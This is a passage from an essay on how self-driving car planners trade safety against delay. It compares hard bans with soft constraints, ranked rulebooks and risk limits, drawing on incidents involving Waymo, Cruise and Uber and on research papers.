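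Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta, for *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*, that its cars wait in busy areas to respond quickly to demand, and that it had worked with its fleet partner to address "this routing behavior". It didn't say what had caused the behaviour. A missing cost would explain it as well as an infinite one, though both explanations are guesses. An empty car delays no passenger, so an extra loop through a quiet street adds almost nothing to the route's total cost unless someone has assigned costs to the noise and traffic.

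### Trips without freeways

Waymo and its regulator have both announced the freeway bans. Waymo's public service in California stayed off freeways until November 2025, although the company had by then been giving freeway rides to employees and their guests for more than a year, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. That month, Waymo announced in *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) that it was opening freeways to some riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

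Telematics Wire's *Waymo Robotaxis hit highways in United States* (2025) reported Waymo's estimate that freeways would cut travel times by up to 50% in some cases. If that is right, the earlier freeway ban had made some trips take up to twice as long. But Waymo was promoting a new service, and its estimate describes the best cases. Riders got a freeway route when it was "meaningfully faster", according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025). This sounds like Waymo replaced the ban with a finite cost, so that cars would take a freeway if it saved enough time, though Waymo may have implemented it some other way.

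In May 2026 Waymo paused all its freeway rides after several of its cars had driven into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Rides on ordinary streets continued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). Freeway rides began to return in late July.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, then banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, as Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

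Waymo responded by suspending freeway driving in its other American markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The cars were still off the freeways on 30 November, when Planetizen published *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

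Waymo wasn't using freeways in San Antonio in October 2026, and the detour roughly doubled the time of one trip. KSAT's *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026) describes a reporter's ride from downtown to the airport. The usual drive takes about 15 minutes in light traffic, but the Waymo took residential streets instead of the highway and needed 31 minutes. This was a single ride, and the station compared it with a typical time, not with a second car driving the highway at the same moment.

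At 20 dollars an hour, 16 extra minutes cost one passenger 5.33 dollars. If a death is priced at 14 million dollars, the detour is worthwhile only when it lowers the total chance of a death by more than about 1 in 2.6 million. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so an average ten-mile drive carries a risk of about 1 in 8 million. Even if the residential streets were perfectly safe, the detour would be worthwhile only if the driverless car were at least three times as dangerous on the highway as the average car is on the average road.

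People walk, cycle and park along the residential streets, and hardly anyone does so on a highway, so the ban very probably exposed more pedestrians to the car. KSAT doesn't report how many people the car passed, so the size of this effect is unknown. The lower speed of the street route reduces the danger to them, though, since a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slow impact.

Some of the risk moves from the driverless car to cars with human drivers. Most of the people KSAT spoke to at the airport said they would choose a car with a driver if it was faster and cost the same, and the reporters took an Uber back. If a passenger chooses a human driver because the Waymo is slow, that driver takes them down the highway instead. Neither Waymo's planner nor statistics on Waymo's crashes account for the danger of that trip.

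### Roads where nobody knows the risk

The San Antonio calculation shows how dangerous the car would have to be on the highway for the detour to be worthwhile. The best argument for banning a road outright is that a regulator may not know whether the car is that dangerous. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

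Raising the cost of hitting a construction worker, even to infinity, would have done little to fix this fault, because a planner that doesn't recognise a construction zone doesn't predict workers in the road. A ban on freeways works because it doesn't depend on the car's perception, and anyone who sees an empty Waymo on a freeway can tell that the company has broken the ban.

Engineers define the conditions in which a driverless system is meant to operate, which they call its operational design domain. Waymo narrowed this domain after an empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road in April 2026 and drove on at reduced speed. While it was still developing a permanent remedy, the company excluded more of the conditions in which its cars were likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Engineers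 can support this restriction without believing that driving in such conditions is infinitely bad, because the company can't yet estimate the risk and has evidence that the software handles it badly.

A ban of this kind can also be lifted. The DMV says it will review the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo can collect some of that evidence with trained staff behind the wheel, which it says it is still doing. An infinite cost in the planner would keep the expected cost infinite even if evidence showed that the risk had fallen, as long as some risk remained.

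Testing may also fail to reveal a fault. Waymo gave freeway rides to employees and guests for more than a year before inviting the public, but its recall report the following June described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). After the May pause, the company made changes and returned, but its cars entered another work zone in November. A regulator that accepted the first round of evidence has some reason to ask for more the second time.

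A narrower ban, covering only freeway segments with scheduled roadworks, would preserve most of the time savings, because the trouble was with construction zones and most miles of freeway have none at any given moment. Waymo calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents". But no schedule would have listed the patrol cars that were slowing traffic on 6 November. Until the software can reliably recognise such situations, a rule that depends on knowing about them in advance will miss some.

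A freeway ban can look successful merely because it stops harm on the freeway. The DMV's stated reasons concern construction workers and other people on the freeway, but the displaced trips run along ordinary streets. Waymo may do well there, since Potter reports the company's own claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A regulator could check the effect of the ban by asking Waymo for the routes its cars took before and after it, along with the extra miles, the pedestrians they passed and the injuries on those streets. Figures on cancelled trips would help too, since some of those passengers will have taken the freeway with a human driver, past the same roadworks.

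## How absolute prohibitions distort driving on the street

When a rule forbids a street, the car can usually take another route. Once it is on a street, it has only seconds to respond to whatever is in front of it. If its rules forbid every way past, it stops.

### A blocked lane

Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a road with one lane in each direction and a shoulder on the right. The car uses the cost function from the pothole example, which favours staying near the centre of the lane and steering smoothly. An obstacle blocks its lane ahead. The car can brake to a stop, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right along the shoulder.

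If an obstacle blocks the lane and both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car can only brake. It stops behind the obstacle and waits until the obstacle moves. A very high finite cost for crossing the boundaries has the same effect. Gerdes and Thornton point out that the car and the obstacle then form a larger obstacle for everyone behind.

With soft constraints, the weights determine which way the car goes. In a passing zone, an engineer can assign a low cost to crossing the centre line, so the car passes on the left. A hard constraint against collisions still stops it from pulling out in front of oncoming traffic. Where the car can't see far enough ahead to pass safely, the engineer can keep that cost high and let the car use the shoulder, either at normal speed or only after it has stopped and found no other way to move.

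Whether going round is worth the risk depends on how long the car would otherwise wait. In the earlier example, a two-minute blockage on a fairly busy street cost the drivers behind about 6.60 dollars, and that cost grows with the square of the time. Suppose passing on the left adds a 1 in 10 million chance of a death, which costs 1.40 dollars at 14 million dollars a death. If the drivers behind could have passed the obstacle alone but can't pass both it and a stopped car, the stopped car causes all of their delay. The cost of that delay reaches 1.40 dollars after about 55 seconds, even without counting the car's own passengers. If a delivery van is likely to stay for five minutes, the car should go round it.

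A planner with hard lane boundaries never makes this comparison, because it counts the cost of waiting only when choosing among the options that the constraints allow. Like the table in Google's patent, it also leaves out the dangers of remaining stopped. Here, drivers who overtake the stopped car spend longer in the oncoming lane because they have to pass two vehicles.

### The frozen robot

Unlike a parked delivery van, people move, so the planner has to predict where they will be. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how a robot doing this in a crowd freezes once its surroundings become so complex that the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe.

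One cause is growing uncertainty. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains how it arises in a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. The filter estimates each person's position and speed, along with a matrix Σ that describes how uncertain those estimates are. When it predicts one step ahead, the uncertainty becomes

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t\,A^{\top} + Q$$

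A is a model of how people move, such as continuing at the same velocity, and Q is the uncertainty that each step adds because people may change speed or direction. A new measurement would shrink Σ, but the planner has no measurements of the future. If its estimate of a person's sideways velocity could be off by half a metre per second in either direction, that person could be anywhere in a strip four metres wide four seconds later. Two such strips can cover the full width of a seven-metre street. A planner with a hard constraint against entering them then has no feasible path.

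Engineers have mostly responded by trying to predict each person more accurately. Trautman argues that this can't solve the problem in general, because a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions. If a group is approaching shoulder to shoulder, for example, their paths leave no gap, so the robot has to go all the way round them or stop. As more people enter a fixed space, the cost of the best remaining path rises without limit.

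Real groups usually open up to let someone through. The planner misses this because it predicts each person's path as if the robot weren't there. Trautman's solution is to predict everyone's paths together, including the robot's:

$$p(f_R, f_1, \ldots, f_n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\psi \prod_{i} p(f_i \mid z_i)$$

Each f is a whole path, with R for the robot, and z stands for the observations so far. The product on the right predicts each path separately, and Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new part is ψ, which makes near-collisions unlikely. For every pair and every moment, it includes a factor

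$$1 - \alpha\, e^{-d^2/2h^2}$$

where d is the distance between the two, α is the strength of the effect and h sets how much room they give each other. With α at 0.99 and h at half a metre, the factor is 0.03 when they are 10 cm apart, 0.40 at half a metre and 0.99 at one and a half metres. Combinations of paths that collide therefore become very improbable, while those in which each side moves over a little remain likely. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, observes what people do and repeats the calculation.

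Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that everyone gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, if someone keeps walking straight ahead, the new observations outweigh the expectation that they will move over, and the robot goes round them.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this with 488 runs in which a robot had to travel six metres through a lunchtime crowd in a university cafeteria. With nearly one person per square metre, the best joint planner performed about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Its caution could itself be hazardous, and Trautman describes a run in which the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. However, an operator stayed within a few metres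 of the robot for safety and probably influenced how the crowd behaved.

Trautman's analysis shows that a robot can freeze even when the penalty for a collision is finite. Lowering the penalty would get the robot moving, but only by making it accept more collisions. Joint prediction gets it moving by correcting an overestimate of the risk. Relying on that correction is more dangerous with a car than with a robot, because a person who fails to move over may die. The car can limit the danger by edging forward while it checks whether people will make room. At 5 km/h, it can stop in less than a metre with the brakes assumed earlier.

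### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

People who adapt to a cautious car may also take advantage of it. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) uses game theory to analyse the crosswalk as a version of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he explains that pedestrians today usually wait even when they have the right of way, because they have more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. If every car reliably yields, pedestrians no longer have these reasons to wait, provided the car has enough room to brake.

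The delay can grow very quickly. If pedestrians arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second and all step out without waiting, a car that needs a gap of T seconds waits on average

$$W = \frac{e^{\lambda T} - 1}{\lambda} - T$$

A car that needs a six-second gap waits about 2 seconds on average if a pedestrian arrives every ten seconds, and 13 seconds if one arrives every three. With one pedestrian a second, the average wait is more than six and a half minutes. Real pedestrians often cross in groups, which leaves longer gaps, but a car could still wait a long time at a busy crosswalk without a traffic light.

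According to a news release from UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, cities may shift towards neighbourhoods designed around walking, while the slow progress of driverless cars in urban traffic may discourage people from adopting them. Where pedestrians already have the right of way, human drivers currently avoid some of this delay by intimidating them.

Pedestrians can exploit driverless cars only if they can recognise them. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that driverless cars will arrive gradually, so a pedestrian who can't tell them from other cars may still wait to cross. Waymo's cars are less protected because their conspicuous roof sensors make them easier to recognise.

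A finite cost for hitting someone wouldn't deter pedestrians from stepping out in front of the car. At $14 million a death, even a 1% chance of killing someone costs $140,000, so any sensible planner brakes for a person who has stepped out. To deter pedestrians, the car would sometimes have to keep going, and few people would accept that. A finite cost makes more difference when someone is standing at the kerb, because the car can slow down and pass, whereas a ban on any chance of a collision would force it to stop for everyone who might step out.

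### Waiting for confirmation in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. The cars idled while they waited, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

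*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but a single car may have stopped several times.

The known causes are a cautious rule and too little remote support. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. KQED reports that the company said at a March 2026 hearing that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If all 70 were on duty, each handled one request a minute, and 100 cars a minute asked for help, the backlog would grow by 30 requests a minute. After an hour, 1,800 cars would be waiting, and the last one would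 wait about 26 minutes.

A rule that makes a car wait for an answer, however long it takes, gives no weight to the delay. The rule does little harm while answers come in seconds, so an engineer could test it for years without noticing the flaw. If crossing without confirmation adds a 1 in 10 million chance of a death, the same arithmetic applies as for the blocked lane. On a busy street, the car should ask only if it expects an answer within about a minute, and otherwise cross when the intersection is clear.

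The stopped cars also blocked people with far more urgent trips. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The earlier ambulance example assigned a cost of 14,000 dollars to a two-minute wait. At that rate, the 40-minute delay would cost about 280,000 dollars. One of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

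Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that a car that merely pauses in a live lane has not reached a minimal risk condition. Smith has been pushing to add a minimum standard to the definition of that term in SAE J3016, the document that defines the levels of driving automation. Without one, a company can count any stop as safe, even one in the middle of an intersection. If a car pauses this way where a human driver wouldn't, Smith would arguably classify it as level 3, which relies on a human to take over, rather than level 4, which doesn't.

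Smith also speculated that the outage might have cut off wireless communication, or that the cars might have rejected everything the remote workers recommended. In the second case, a hard constraint in the software would have overruled a person. Waymo's account suggests that the backlog was the cause instead. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car might have required moving another first. A planner that counts only the delay from its own car's stop will underestimate the cost when hundreds of similar cars stop for the same reason.

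Waymo says it has since given its cars more information about outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". In a similar jam in San Francisco the following July, cars stuck in traffic after a fireworks display ran out of battery in the road, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). That jam apparently had nothing to do with caution.

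### Pulling over with someone underneath

A car can also do harm by pulling over when it should stay still. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash, concluded that the driverless car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The woman fell out of view of the car's laser scanner, and the car's left wheel ran over her before it stopped.

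The car then moved off again and drove about 20 feet to pull over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. Cruise acknowledged that the car had classified the collision as a side impact, when it had hit her with its front.

According to a recall report published by the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, the software chose between pulling over and staying put after a collision based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The known cause was therefore a perception error that triggered the wrong rule. Fox Business reports that Exponent also found a location error. The car didn't recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, where pulling over would achieve little.

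Staying put would have cost less even if the car had been in the middle of the road. In the earlier example, a four-minute blockage cost about $26.50. At that cost, and at $14 million per death, the car should stay still if moving carries more than about a 1 in 530,000 chance of killing someone. If the car blocked the lane for an hour and nobody turned off onto another street, the delay would cost about $6,000, and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 2,300. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and can no longer see her should assume that the risk of killing someone by moving is much higher than either threshold.

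### Stops without a known cause

On 1 March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* describes a bystander's video in which the car straddles the road, creeps forward, stops again and then pulls into a parking garage. BGR gives no cause. A ban on crossing a lane line could produce this behaviour, but so could uncertainty in predicting the ambulance's path or a slow reply from a remote worker.

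The same month, people in Culver City, California, complained that Waymo cars kept getting stuck while turning right at one intersection, forcing drivers behind them to change lanes. According to FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*, the cause was unclear and Waymo had not replied to questions. Repeated stops at one place suggest that something about the intersection triggers them. Witnesses can't tell whether the planner forbids the turn or the sensors keep detecting an obstacle that isn't there. To find out, an investigator would need to know which trajectories the planner considered and why it rejected them.

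### Failures to stop

Other accidents happen because a car brakes too little or too late. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A higher cost for hitting someone would have helped little, as with the construction zones that Waymo's cars failed to recognise.

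About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an imminent collision but suppressed hard braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently, and they relied on the human operator to intervene. The operator was looking at her phone, which the board named as the immediate cause of the crash, and the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

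An unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision, so suppose it costs 50 dollars on average. By Tefft's averages, a pedestrian hit at 63 km/h has roughly a 40% risk of death, so hitting one costs about 5.6 million dollars in expected deaths. Braking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision exceeds about 1 in 110,000. Instead, the software absolutely prohibited hard braking for one second, however likely the collision was. If the car had started braking at once, with the half-second delay assumed earlier, it would have hit her at about 50 km/h, where the average risk of death is closer to 25%.

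Waymo's recalls over school buses and flooded roads also involved too little caution. BGR reports that the 2025 recall came after Waymo cars passed stopped school buses in Texas more than five times. In one incident, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. BGR doesn't explain whether the software failed to detect the bus's stop sign or misjudged how to respond to it. If it misjudged, a hard constraint would suit this case well, because the rule is clear, the car can almost always obey it, and the wait is usually short.

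The flooded-road recall covered nearly 3,800 cars, and BGR mentions an empty car that a flood swept into a creek. In the April incident described earlier, the car detected the water but drove on at reduced speed, so the known fault was its choice of action. It should have turned back, although slowing down is often a reasonable response to uncertainty. Raising the cost of all harms might correct this choice, but it would also make cars hesitate more at dark traffic lights.

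### What the caution buys

Waymo's crash record is the strongest argument for its cautious driving. A peer-reviewed study by Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the study's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in the result, but errors in the benchmark alone would be unlikely to explain such a large difference. At the San Francisco hearing, the company also claimed an 88% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death in the city.

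These figures don't show how much of the benefit comes from stopping readily. Driverless cars never drink or look at a phone, and they watch every direction at once, which would prevent many crashes even if they drove as briskly as people do. Crash rates also leave out harm from blocked roads, such as any harm to a patient whose ambulance has to wait behind a stalled car.

The official prices can be used to estimate roughly how much delay added safety could justify. At the American rate of about 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles, a car that prevented all of them would save about 17.5 cents a mile, the price of about half a minute of one passenger's time. In city traffic at 15 mph, a mile takes four minutes, so extra caution that lengthened every trip by more than about 13% would cost more in time than the lives it saved were worth. Counting injuries would raise that limit considerably.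 A passenger may gladly accept a longer ride for a safer one, but the drivers behind have no choice, and counting their delay would lower the limit.

Late in 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Waymo had made its cars more assertive in traffic. The company appears to have decided that they were losing too much time. The 56.7 million miles end in January 2025, so most of that driving came before the change. Comparing crash rates and travel times on the same streets before and after the change would help show how much of the earlier hesitation had made anyone safer.

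## Ranked rules, soft constraints and risk limits

A planner can give safety a strong priority without giving it an infinite cost. Engineers can assign a high but finite cost to breaking a ban, rank the rules so that the car breaks less important ones first, limit the probability of a harm, or forbid careless driving instead of harm itself. With any of these methods, the car can often keep moving where a strict ban would stop it. Each method still needs a number that sets the trade-off between safety and other goals, though that number may be expressed as a distance or a probability.

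### Soft constraints

To set up a soft constraint, an engineer supplies a function g that measures how far a trajectory x goes past some limit, such as a lane line. The planner then solves

$$\min_{x,\,s}\; J(x) + \rho\, s \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) \le s,\;\; s \ge 0$$

J is the ordinary cost function, and ρs is the penalty described earlier for breaking the limit by an amount s. Engineers call s a slack variable.

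Suppose a parked van narrows the lane, and the most comfortable path runs one metre over a double yellow line. If the car crosses the line by d metres, squeezing past the van has a cost of 5(1 − d)² units. This cost falls by about 10 units per metre over the first few centimetres, and more slowly after that. With the penalty ρ at 4 units per metre, the car crosses by 60 cm. With ρ above 10, the penalty for crossing is larger than the reduction in the squeezing cost from the start, so the car stays behind the line, just as it would with a hard constraint.

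Engineers call a penalty exact when it reproduces the hard constraint in this way. The threshold, 10 in this example, is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the cost of the best path would fall if the limit were loosened. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. With a penalty proportional to s and a weight above some finite value, the car keeps every constraint it can and otherwise breaks the constraints as little as possible.

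An engineer can also square the slack, which makes the problem smoother and easier to solve. But the penalty for the first millimetre over the line is then almost zero, so no finite weight makes the penalty exact.

| Weight ρ | Crossing if the penalty is ρs | Crossing if the penalty is ρs² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 cm | 56 cm |
| 20 | 0 | 20 cm |
| 100 | 0 | 5 cm |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.5 cm |

If a fallen crate forces the car to cross the line by at least 80 cm, the car crosses by exactly 80 cm under every penalty in the table.

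The threshold changes from scene to scene. Suppose ρ is 20 dollars per metre and the car has to cross the line by 1.5 metres to pass a van that blocks the lane completely, so crossing costs 30 dollars. By the earlier figures, a four-minute blockage costs the drivers behind 26.50 dollars and a five-minute one about 41, so the car waits out a four-minute blockage but crosses the line for a five-minute one. Gerdes and Thornton describe the high cost as something the solver brings in only when the problem becomes infeasible, but this holds only if ρ is above the threshold in every scene the car encounters. In the five-minute case, the car could have kept the rule by waiting, and it broke the rule because waiting cost more than crossing. Many people would want it to cross, but then ρ is just the price of crossing a line.

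Gerdes and Thornton also use soft constraints to rank collisions. They propose three rules, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

1. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless it can only avoid doing so by breaking the first rule.
3. It should not hit any other object, unless it can only avoid doing so by breaking one of the first two.

The engineer gives the first rule the largest slack penalty and the third the smallest. Gerdes and Thornton admit that the results won't always be best, since a minor injury to a pedestrian might cost society less than heavy property damage. They expect unavoidable collisions to be rare enough that people will accept this in return for a car that clearly puts human life first.

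The ranking is harder to apply when collisions are uncertain. Suppose the car can swerve left and certainly hit an oncoming car, or swerve right with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a cyclist. If any chance of hitting the cyclist breaks the first rule, the car swerves left into the oncoming car. If hitting a car instead has a cost of 1 and hitting a cyclist a cost of 10, the expected cost is 1 on the left and 0.01 on the right, so the car swerves right. An engineer could keep the strict ranking and ignore chances as small as 1 in 1,000, but would then have to choose the cut-off.

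### A planner with four tiers of penalties

Hajieghrary and colleagues built a research planner along these lines at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers. The top tier covers collisions and road edges, the second covers speed limits, traffic lights and keeping to the route, the third covers comfort, and the fourth covers the distance to other vehicles. The penalty weights run from 100 million down to 1. Only the physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are hard constraints. The planner looks three seconds ahead and makes a new plan ten times a second.

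The researchers squared the slacks because their solver then failed less often, and they accept that this makes the penalty for small violations almost zero. With a weight of 100 million, a slack of 0.0001 in the top tier adds a penalty of one unit, the same as a slack of 1 in the bottom tier. They also say the weights favour the higher tiers but don't guarantee them priority, so a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small breach of a safety rule.

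The planner was tested in 150 simulated scenes based on traffic recorded by Waymo. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, it complied about as often as the recorded human drivers, with an average difference of 0.04 percentage points. It did worse than they did on a few rules, keeping to the speed limit 2.3 points less often and to the drivable surface 2.1 points less often. The planner relaxed both of its top-tier rules more often than its speed limit, which belongs to the tier below. It relaxed the limit on distance from other road users in about 2.5% of steps, the road-edge limit in 4.9%, and the speed limit in 1.6%. A breach of the distance limit is not a collision, and the pattern may arise partly because small violations carry little penalty.

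A less obvious weakness of the design is that all the rules in a tier share one slack at each step, to save computing time. Once the planner has incurred the penalty for half a unit of slack to get past another car, it can also break the road-edge limit by half a unit with no added penalty. The units also don't match, because the collision rule measures violations in square metres and the road-edge rule measures them in metres. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest dividing each violation by its own threshold.

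Twelve of the 25 rules in the scoring system, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks, have no term in the planner. High scores on those rules are weak evidence that the planner follows them, because the rules rarely applied in the test scenes.

Widely spaced weights also cause the numerical trouble described earlier. With a limit of 90 milliseconds per plan, the solver ran out of time on about 12% of plans and returned unfinished answers. In a separate run, the worst unfinished plan put the vehicle 15.5 metres from where the plan's own steering and acceleration would have taken it. The software therefore keeps the steering and acceleration from an unfinished plan and uses them to recalculate the vehicle's position.

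The planner does have one clear advantage over a single opaque score. It records which rules the car broke at each step and by how much, so an engineer can check afterwards.

### Rulebooks

Instead of encoding a ranking in weights, an engineer can give the planner the ranking itself. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how they did this at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv. Each rule r is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. An engineer then ranks the rules. Two rules may share a rank, and some pairs may stay unranked, so the order is only partial. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

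$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some } r' \text{ ranked above } r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In other words, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x must violate a more important rule less than y does.

One of their examples has a car approaching an obstacle, with four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close |
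|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes |
| b | No | No | Yes |
| c | No | Yes | No |
| d (longer than c) | No | Yes | No |

The rule against getting blocked ranks highest and the preference for short paths lowest. The rules on lane-keeping and clearance lie between them, and neither ranks above the other. Paths b, c and d all beat a, and c beats d, but the rulebook doesn't determine whether b or c is better. Censi and colleagues see this as a strength, because a regulator could fix the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. If an engineer ranks lane-keeping above clearance, the car takes b and squeezes past. With the opposite ranking, it takes c and crosses the line. The researchers got both results when they ran the planner for nuTonomy's test car, a Renault Zoe.

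A rulebook ranks options instead of ruling them out, so the planner can still pick the least bad one when every option is terrible. A car with hard constraints may have no permitted option left. But if the rules are ranked in a single order, the rulebook gives them lexical priority, meaning that no improvement on a lower-ranked rule can justify a worse violation of a higher-ranked one.

The 2019 version of rulebooks compares known outcomes. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend the approach to uncertain outcomes, where lexical priority causes the most problems.

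Both papers point out that an ordinary weighted sum results when all the rules share a rank. Censi and colleagues allow engineers to merge equally ranked rules in this way, which brings back the need to weight one rule against another. In one of their tests, the car has to change lanes before a turn, but a stationary vehicle delays the lane change until the car is close to the intersection. The planner adds the penalty for a late lane change to the penalty for turning sharply multiplied by a weight c, and the path depends on c.

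The way violations are measured also creates trade-offs within a single rule. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring speeding by the time spent over the limit multiplied by the largest excess speed. Ten seconds at up to 5 km/h over then counts the same as five seconds at up to 10 km/h over. For unavoidable collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies. If that energy grows with the square of the speed, hitting four people at 37 km/h counts as worse than hitting one at 68 km/h. Yet Tefft's averages imply 0.4 expected deaths from the four impacts and 0.5 from the single one. If deaths are what matters, the rule should measure expected deaths, however uncertain the estimate.

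A ranking can also put the wrong thing first. In another test, the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. It could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault took priority over avoiding others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. The second crash happened at a higher speed, though a company worried about lawsuits might still prefer it.

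Censi and colleagues report about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production code and estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take around 200, including one against scaring farm animals. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark that scores planners with rulebooks, handles long lists by ranking groups of rules. The best order depends on context. For example, an ambulance on duty may rank progress above the rules of the road and drive against traffic. *ScenicRules* includes an algorithm that starts from a default order and swaps groups to match people's judgements about sample trajectories as closely as possible.

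Some sets of judgements do not fit any ranking of the rules. Someone might approve of a car crossing the line by 10 cm to save a minute, but not by a metre to save a second. If lane-keeping ranks above progress, the car does neither, and if progress ranks higher, it does both. To match both judgements, the planner has to weigh how far the car crosses the line against how much time it saves.

### Ranking with a tolerance

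Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, soften a strict ranking by letting the planner give up a little of a higher aim. They call the allowance "slack", but it is a tolerance chosen in advance, unlike the slack variable in a soft constraint. In situation S, the planner first finds the best value it can reach on the top aim. It then keeps every action A that satisfies

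$$\max_{A'} Q_1(S, A') - Q_1(S, A) \le (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

and picks among those by the second aim. Q₁ is the value of an action on the top aim, δ is the total tolerance, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The factor (1 − γ) stops small concessions from piling up. With γ at 0.9 and a tolerance of ten seconds, the car may give up one second at each intersection. Even if it does so every time, the weighted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which never exceeds ten.

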